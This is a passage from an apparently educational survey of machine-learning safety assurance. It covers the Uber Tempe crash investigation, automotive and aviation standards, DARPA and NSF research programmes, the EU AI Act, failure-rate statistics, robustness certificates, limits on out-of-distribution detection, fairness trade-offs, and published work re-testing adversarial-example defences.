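Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and started again. The software also didn't include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian, so it could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking them steadily as a pedestrian, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary.

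The car's records show what happened next. The first detection came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
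| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it always predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

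At this point the software did nothing for a second. Uber had built in the delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but impact was 1.2 seconds away when the delay began. Immediate braking within these limits would have slowed it by only about 8 mph. But the software was designed not to brake hard if it could not prevent a collision entirely. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

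#### The people and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the drive looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's. A British research organisation later recreated the collision with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It filmed its operators but rarely checked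 the recordings. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

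The investigators saw the operator's inattention as more than a personal failing. People are bad at monitoring automated systems for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Improving a network's accuracy may therefore make the human backup less reliable, and no test of the network alone would detect that.

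### What a crash report can establish about a learned component

A report like this one can show how errors combine, as well as the sequence of events. fortiss' *Safe AI* explains that in such systems perception is often learned, while conventional software usually does the planning. If Uber's car followed that pattern, a neural network produced the unstable labels and conventional software used them to make a false prediction. Some of the labels were nearly right, since a woman pushing a bicycle looks partly like a bicycle. If the software had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, it would have had several seconds of evidence that she was moving sideways into the car's path.

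A test set of single images would not reveal this problem. A detector that labelled 95% of video frames correctly and processed ten frames a second would make a mistake every two seconds on average, and in Uber's design each mistake would have erased an object's history. The same detector might be adequate in a car that kept a record of where objects had been.

The records contain much less about why the network went wrong. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report on the same crash, lists each label and the sensor that produced it. To find out whether the darkness, the bicycle or the woman's position in the road caused the errors, someone would have to vary these one at a time and run the network again.

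IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor. Even with these, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many people crossed in front of the cars safely.

Evidence that Uber fixed the problem is also limited. Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking, keep an object's history and brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid, so the test was like checking a skin classifier on an image from its training set.

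NTSB investigators acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop. They recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments before testing, and that it evaluate them. Submission was then voluntary, and 16 companies had done it, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Officials in Pennsylvania told the investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the state's new testing guidance. The crash affected the rules for testing cars, but it can't explain the first research programmes, because they had already begun.

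### Why existing safety standards did not fit

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. Engineers who follow it start from a hazard, such as a car braking for no reason, and derive a safety goal from it. They then break the goal into requirements and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it.

A requirement such as "detect pedestrians" is hard to handle this way because nobody can write down everything that makes an image an image of a pedestrian. That is why engineers use a neural network. They specify the task mostly through examples, and no particular weight implements any particular requirement. Engineers also normally check that their tests run every line and branch of a program. This check is uninformative for a typical network, which performs the same multiplications on every image. A single photograph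 can run nearly all of the code without showing how the network will handle the next one.

As Robohub's *The infrastructure of life* points out, certification assumes that a system will not change afterwards, so a system that learns in use invalidates its certificate. Freezing the network avoids this problem until the developer retrains it. Retraining may change any part of the network's behaviour, so someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

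Safety engineers began to document these gaps. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019) as a first step towards recognised good practice. An appendix describes what an automotive standard lacked for machine learning.

ISO 26262 also concentrates on malfunctions, and in Tempe the car's software reported none. Its sensors worked, and the braking delay operated as Uber had designed it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Under it, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, make the known hazards safer, and search for unknown ones. The weakness is that nobody can count the unknown hazards,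 so engineers have to infer from a long and varied search that few remain.

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically on AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, management of training and test data, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took a similar approach in guidance whose second issue appeared in 2024. It covers machine learning that assists a human crew or works alongside it. The agency asks for "learning assurance" instead of tracing requirements to code. Applicants define the system's operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions, and that performance carries over to new data. The guidance excludes systems that keep learning in flight, so in practice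 it adopts the compromise that Kurd and Kelly suggested two decades earlier.

Much now depends on whether a dataset is "representative". A company might collect a million images of Tempe's streets but have very few of someone wheeling a bicycle across one at night. It would have to think of that case before it could notice the gap. Bishop's density estimate could flag an unusual input, but it wouldn't determine what the car should do next.

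### What an assurance case for a learned component contains

Engineers can bring such evidence together in an assurance case, a method older than machine learning. Kurd and Kelly set out their four criteria in a notation designed for such cases.

Suppose Uber had written one for the Tempe tests. Its main claim might have been that the cars, on mapped streets at up to 45 mph and outside heavy rain or snow, would endanger pedestrians no more than a careful driver would. To support that claim, Uber would have had to list the ways the perception system could endanger someone, including by missing a pedestrian, detecting one too late or repeatedly changing how it classified one. For each error, it would have needed evidence that the error was rare enough or that another part of the system would make it harmless.

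Some of that evidence would concern the network, such as test results for people crossing at night away from crosswalks. Those results would have to show how soon the system settled on a correct path and how often it chose the right label. Other evidence would concern the braking and the operator. Because the software waited a second for a human to act, the case would have had to include a claim that the operator would be watching the road. Uber's own records contradicted that claim, since the company had caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked.

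Every item of evidence also depends on assumptions about the conditions of use. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, calls the evidence for a learned component "conditional evidence". It counts only while those conditions hold, so the system needs monitors that check them during operation. For instance, a test of the detector on lit streets provides little evidence of how well it works once the street lights fail.

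The NTSB mentions UL 4600, a standard then in preparation on how to build a safety case for highly automated vehicles. It was meant for finished products, and investigators did not expect it to give thorough guidance on road tests like Uber's. Safety cases also have a more basic limitation, because the company that wants to use the system usually writes them, and they leave out any hazard that nobody thinks of.

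### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

The defence agency DARPA announced a programme on these problems on 16 August 2017, seven months before the Tempe crash. Sandeep Neema, who ran it, cited press coverage of a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in his slides for prospective applicants. The armed forces wanted vehicles that needed fewer operators, but on its programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA described machine learning techniques as "inherently unpredictable" and without the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. DARPA (2017) also ruled out relying on road trials alone, which might take decades, and had little confidence in simulation for rare disasters.

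Industry had noticed the same problem. Intel had begun sponsoring a Stanford team that extended automated proof tools to neural networks in safety-critical systems, according to *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), a blog post by a member of Intel Labs.

DARPA's central idea was "continual assurance". Developers would provisionally establish at the design stage that a system was safe and worked correctly, then keep checking this in use as the system and its surroundings changed. Some teams were to develop design and proof methods. Others were to develop monitors that detect when conditions have drifted from the training data, or assurance cases that a computer could update while the vehicle was running.

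Neema gave applicants illustrative targets. Teams would begin with one or two simple learned components and end with four to six complex ones. The monitors' use of the vehicle's computing resources would fall from 50% to 10%. The number of physical trials needed for assurance, then 10,000 to 100,000, would fall by a factor of 1,000. The last target is the most ambitious, because analysis and simulation would have to replace nearly all the direct evidence.

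DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first 18 months. On a small test aircraft that was taxiing, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers disturbed or covered the camera's view, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. An underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map, using less time and energy than before.

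A team from HRL Laboratories, working with a military off-road vehicle, came closest to the original idea. It built mathematical models of the learned components and used a computer to check proofs that the models were safe. A monitor then measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model, because the proofs are evidence about the vehicle's safety only while the two stay close.

These demonstrations covered chosen problems, and DARPA published no failure rates with them. They show that a monitor can detect a covered camera when its designers expect one. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world. The schedule had two more phases, ending in 2022. The aims of the next phase included hazard coverage and robustness to changing environments.

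### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened a related programme in February 2023 with two private partners, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The planned budget was $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it out of concern about risks from advanced AI.

In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF directly criticised the standard held-out test, saying that a fixed test set gives "only limited assurance" once a system meets unprecedented conditions. NSF accepted that guarantees for every possible input might be impossible, and suggested testing instead on data that researchers generate systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. Researchers who claimed that a system was safe would have to provide "rigorous evidence", either from mathematical proof or from analysis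 backed by experiments.

Applicants had to define safety in plain English, identify the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. NSF would return proposals for the larger grants without review if they did not include experiments on an actual learning system. It also refused to fund projects that improved safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks.

The new programme funded research on failures that happen without an attacker, including silent ones, such as a model giving a confident answer on unfamiliar inputs. It excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries, which NSF was already funding at the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Together, the programme and the center cover much of what people call trustworthy machine learning.

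NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round. A team at Wisconsin would develop methods for detecting unfamiliar data. Princeton researchers would build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. University of Virginia researchers would generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which self-driving software fails, then use them to improve it. Several projects concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and may do something dangerous in the process. At least two dealt with generative AI, which suggests the subject was spreading quickly beyond vehicles. These were plans, so they show what kinds of evidence NSF chose to fund but not whether the researchers obtained it.

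### The EU AI Act

Pressure also came from people who wrote principles and laws. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list 32 policy frameworks that governments, companies and campaign groups issued between 2016 and 2019, 18 of them in 2018. The survey connects these frameworks to technical methods, but under "safety and security" it focuses on security and privacy. A reader who came to the field through policy could easily miss the problems the crash investigators dealt with.

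The European Union went beyond principles and passed the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education and policing, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many diagnostic programs. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these duties because they have their own safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

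Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. Providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Systems must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and those that continue to learn must not reinforce their own biased outputs. Where relevant, providers must also guard against corrupted training data and adversarial examples, both of which the Act names.

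The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy. For a skin classifier, it doesn't specify whether 80% balanced accuracy is appropriate, or whether a company should measure it on tidy benchmark images or on images from an ordinary clinic. Legislators left such details to technical standards and asked the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what counts as a valid test.

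The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for these standards. They released the first major draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. As passed, the Act would have applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until standards and other guidance were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

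## What testing and proof can show in principle

The people who write the technical standards for the AI Act will have to decide how much testing is enough. Part of the answer is statistical, because the number of trials limits how low a failure rate testing can establish.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a skin classifier labels N images and gets every one right. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the images are independent of each other, the chance of N correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^N. To find out how large p could plausibly be, we look for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

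(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Any higher failure rate would make a run without failures less than 5% likely, so after such a run a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

For 10,000 images, the bound is 0.03%. A screening service that handles a million images a year could still make up to 300 errors without contradicting the test. One failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

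Real skin classifiers make far more errors than this, so the bound matters more for rare, very serious failures, such as fatal crashes.

### Why road tests need so many miles

In 2013 there were 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By then, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

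DARPA used a much larger figure from the same report to justify its Assured Autonomy programme: 11 billion miles and 500 years. This is the distance needed to show that cars are better than human drivers, when they really are 20% better and some people still die during the test. Kalra and Paddock wanted 95% confidence and also 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the cars' rate, the distance is

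n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

Over 11.3 billion miles, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and 99 with the safer cars. Chance would typically move the second number up or down by about 10, the square root of 99, so the gap of 25 deaths is about 2.5 times the typical variation. The 1.645 in the formula limits the risk of a false claim of improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time.

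Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are really 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

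The 500-year estimate depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars the test would take about five years, but the public would be sharing the road with them before they were proven safe. Companies now run fleets large enough to compare some crash rates directly. But to estimate death rates from minor crash rates, they have to assume that fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths, and a car that rarely scrapes a bumper might still fail to recognise a pedestrian at night.

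*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation is good enough with 99 expected deaths, so the estimate of 11 billion miles holds, but it fails for much safer cars. If cars had 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula would give only about 70 million miles, yet even driving that far without a death would not be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

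The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, so a self-driving car that was safer than human drivers at the start of a long test might not be safer at the end.

### What breaks the calculation

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If 10,000 skin images come from 500 patients, with 20 similar photographs each, the test may provide little more information than 500 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to about 0.6%. Cars that run the same software share its flaws, so one foggy morning could cause many failures at once.

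The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. A million miles of driving in Arizona sunshine provide very little evidence about driving in snow, and a company that moves its cars to another city changes the mixture.

The third assumption is that the software doesn't change. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count to zero, and no company would go 12.5 years without updating its software. Engineers can argue that an update was too small to matter, but after retraining they would need separate evidence for this.

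A subtler problem arises when developers change the software after each failure and restart the test until they get a clean run. If the changes do nothing and the true failure rate is 3/N, each attempt has a 5% chance of being clean. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is about 51%. Anyone who sees only the last run will be far too confident in the software.

### What a proof has to assume

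In formal verification, engineers write down a property in mathematical logic and use software to prove that a system has it, or to find a counterexample. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing writes the traditional task as

M ⊨ P,

which means that the system M satisfies the property P. For example, M could be a program and P the statement that it returns a positive number for every whole number it receives. Engineers often add assumptions about the environment, E, such as how the operating system behaves, and prove E, M ⊨ P. For machine learning, Wing proposes

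D, M ⊨ P,

where D stands for the data. D includes the data that developers have for training and testing, and also the unseen data that the model will meet in use.

Specifying the unseen data is the hard part. "Every whole number" exactly describes what the simple program may receive, but nobody has an exact description of every photograph a clinic might take. Allowing every possible grid of pixels would make the specification too broad, because most grids look like static and have no correct diagnosis. Allowing only images similar to the training set would leave out the cases that worry people most.

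Wing also points out that a proof can be circular, because its assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones developers made when they built the model. In that case, any mistakes in those assumptions would also affect the proof. She suggests checking the specification separately with statistical tools, or starting with one small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step. Both would help, but a statistical check can only use data already collected, so it can't rule out later changes, such as the use of a new camera next year.

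### A guarantee for small changes

Researchers often avoid this difficulty by choosing a D they can define exactly, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee of this kind that works for any image classifier. Their method makes thousands of copies of the image, adds random noise to each copy separately, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label.

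To measure the distance between two images, they square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two possible labels, a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning one, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the label "benign", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

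The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that "benign" would lose the most votes if the classifier divided the two labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even then, "benign" keeps its majority until the change reaches R.

For a large network, p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the zero-failure bound is useful again. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.7. The bound's assumptions hold here because the computer draws each noise pattern independently from the same distribution.

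Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a guarantee that holds out to a chosen radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, with a classifier that got 67% right on unaltered images. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 12% and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%. More noise extends the guarantee but also hides details the classifier needs.

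Progress since then has been moderate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, and 41.4% to 61.9% on chest X-rays at radii from 0.5 to 1. Some of the best ImageNet results come from methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents an alternative that is 9 to 12 times faster but has lower certified accuracy.

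A model's true accuracy under attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy against a particular attack. Certified accuracy may be too low, since an image may be safe even if nobody can prove it, and accuracy against one attack may be too high, since a different attack might succeed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

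A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A typical ImageNet classifier takes in about 150,000 values, and darkening all of them by a single step, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5. The classifier may well still label the image correctly, but a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover this change. Rotating the photograph or using a different camera usually changes the pixels far more. Wing therefore calls for proofs about changes that are meaningful for the task, such as rotation and darkening.

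The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. It is weaker if an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, under this threat model, the largest change that current smoothing techniques can usefully certify shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values, so four times as many values would halve it.

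A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a missed melanoma can have a large certified radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, adds that users may wrongly assume the image is unaltered. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph before the hospital certifies it. If the change is smaller than the radius, the original would have received the same label, so no harm is done. But a larger change can produce a wrong label with a large certified radius. The paper warns that such guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security".

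### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

Even if nobody can specify all the unseen data, a program might recognise inputs that differ from its training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some training method, using only familiar data, approaches the best achievable error rate as the amount of data increases. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

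They proved that no method can do this if every combination is allowed. The difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. Suppose a blurry photograph could equally well show a common mole, which the program was trained to recognize, or a kind of scar that was absent from its training data. The program should treat the photograph as a mole if unfamiliar conditions make up 1% of cases, but raise an alarm if they make up 90%. It can't learn from the training data how common unfamiliar cases are, because the data contain none.

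Removing the overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for data that never overlap, under three conditions:

- The available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different ways they can divide up a set of points. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet this condition.
- At least one of them can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.
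- For every input, at least one of them would mark it as unfamiliar.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that lifting all restrictions on the classifiers doesn't solve the problem. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar data could lie in any of them.

They also found conditions under which detection works. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones, a program can flag every input further than τ from every training example. It will never miss an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar data also fit into a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, though for images the number could be enormous.

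A photograph of a dog is probably far from every skin image in this sense. But a rare skin cancer may look almost exactly like a common one, and a doctor would most want the program to catch that case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well partly because the benchmarks have convenient properties. If so, a high score would be good evidence that a detector can flag dog photographs, but only weak evidence that it can flag rare cancers.

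### Why fairness criteria conflict

Fairness has its own impossibility results. Suppose again that melanoma affects 10% of patients in group A and 2% in group B, and that a classifier screens 1,000 people from each. In each group, it catches 80% of the melanomas, and half of the people it flags have melanoma.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with melanoma | 100 | 20 |
| Melanomas caught | 80 | 16 |
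| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the classifier is equally likely to detect melanoma in patients who have it. But healthy people in group A are more than five times as likely to face a needless biopsy. The clinic could lower the threshold for group B until 8.9% of its healthy patients were flagged, as in group A. If the classifier still caught 16 melanomas in group B, it would also flag about 87 healthy people, and only 16% of positive results would be correct.

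Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of people who have the condition, FPR the share of healthy people flagged, PPV the share of flagged people who have the condition, and FNR the share of cases missed. If two groups have different values of p but the same PPV and FNR, their FPR must differ, unless the classifier flags no healthy people or catches no cases.

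US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no adjustment could have equalised all of these rates unless the predictions were perfect.

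Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three requirements: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the condition is the same in both groups, and the average score among people who don't have it is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. All three can nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds.

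The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software, so returning decisions to doctors or judges wouldn't avoid the conflict. Someone has to decide which inequality does more harm. For skin cancer, equal detection rates seem more important than equal rates of needless biopsy, because a missed melanoma can kill. In a court, a false alarm may lead to an innocent person being locked up, so the case for equalising false alarm rates is much stronger.

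### Where each guarantee applies

In *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2023) divide a data analysis into four steps and ask how trust can break down at each. They leave out security and privacy, but their steps also help show where guarantees against attacks fit.

| Step | A possible failure in a skin classifier | What theory contributes |
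|---|---|---|
| From the real-world goal to a goal for the available data | The clinic's patients differ from those in the dataset | Conditions under which a program can detect unfamiliar inputs |
| From that goal to a mathematical problem | The loss treats a missed melanoma like a needless biopsy | Proof that some definitions of fairness conflict, but no way to choose between them |
| From the problem to an algorithm | The method doesn't achieve the robustness it aims for | The smoothing guarantee |
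| From the algorithm to code | A programmer scales the pixels wrongly, so every certified radius is wrong | Little, unless someone also verifies the code |

Testing the finished program can catch mistakes in all of the last three steps at once, which is an advantage over a theorem about an algorithm on paper. It helps with the first step only to the extent that the test cases resemble future patients.

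Broderick and colleagues observe that much research addresses whether algorithms achieve their mathematical goals, probably because that question has a fairly objective answer. They base this mostly on their own field, Bayesian statistics, and did not count papers. The first step is harder to check, as one of their examples shows. A co-author combined seven randomised trials of small loans, each in a different country, to estimate whether such loans help people. The model was carefully designed and ran on well-tested software, but the estimated average effects were still sensitive to removing less than 1% of the data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of a dataset for testing, can't show whether the result will carry over to an eighth country, because it assumes new data come from the same source as the old.

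## Experiments that re-tested adversarial defences and explanation methods

Most defences against adversarial examples have no proof of robustness. Their developers instead attack the defended model and report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly. A stronger attack can only lower that figure, so the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Several groups have re-tested published defences, and most of the defences did much worse the second time.

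### How the attacks work

Researchers had studied since about 2004 how spammers might get past learned filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a deep network give it a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were almost invisible, and other networks also mislabelled many of the altered photographs.

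Later researchers mostly fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most harmful one:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i.

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network, L the loss and δ the change, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 3% of the range. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships.

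The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves every pixel value a small step that way, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats from the new point.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such tiny changes work because they add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. Suppose the correct label's lead over a wrong one is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight has size 0.05. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the lead falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, so a lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 2.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the lead by about 0.09. Deep networks are more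 complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predicted labels, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. But softmax then gives the top label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found a published model with this problem. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

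In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence can spoil the gradient and found a way round each.

| What spoils the gradient | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable derivative, such as some methods of cleaning up the image | Run the step as usual, but treat it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient |
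| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of calculations that shrinks the gradient to nothing or blows it up | Rewrite the problem in other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. None came with proofs, but their developers said they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy.

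The other two used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' reported results.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test attack is too weak. One sign is that an attack with one step beats an attack with many. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could replace the whole picture. Other researchers began to accept a defence if its tests showed none of the listed signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that an attack can be too weak without showing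 any of them.

### Thirteen more defences

Testing practice improved quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and found that every one was weaker than its developers had reported.

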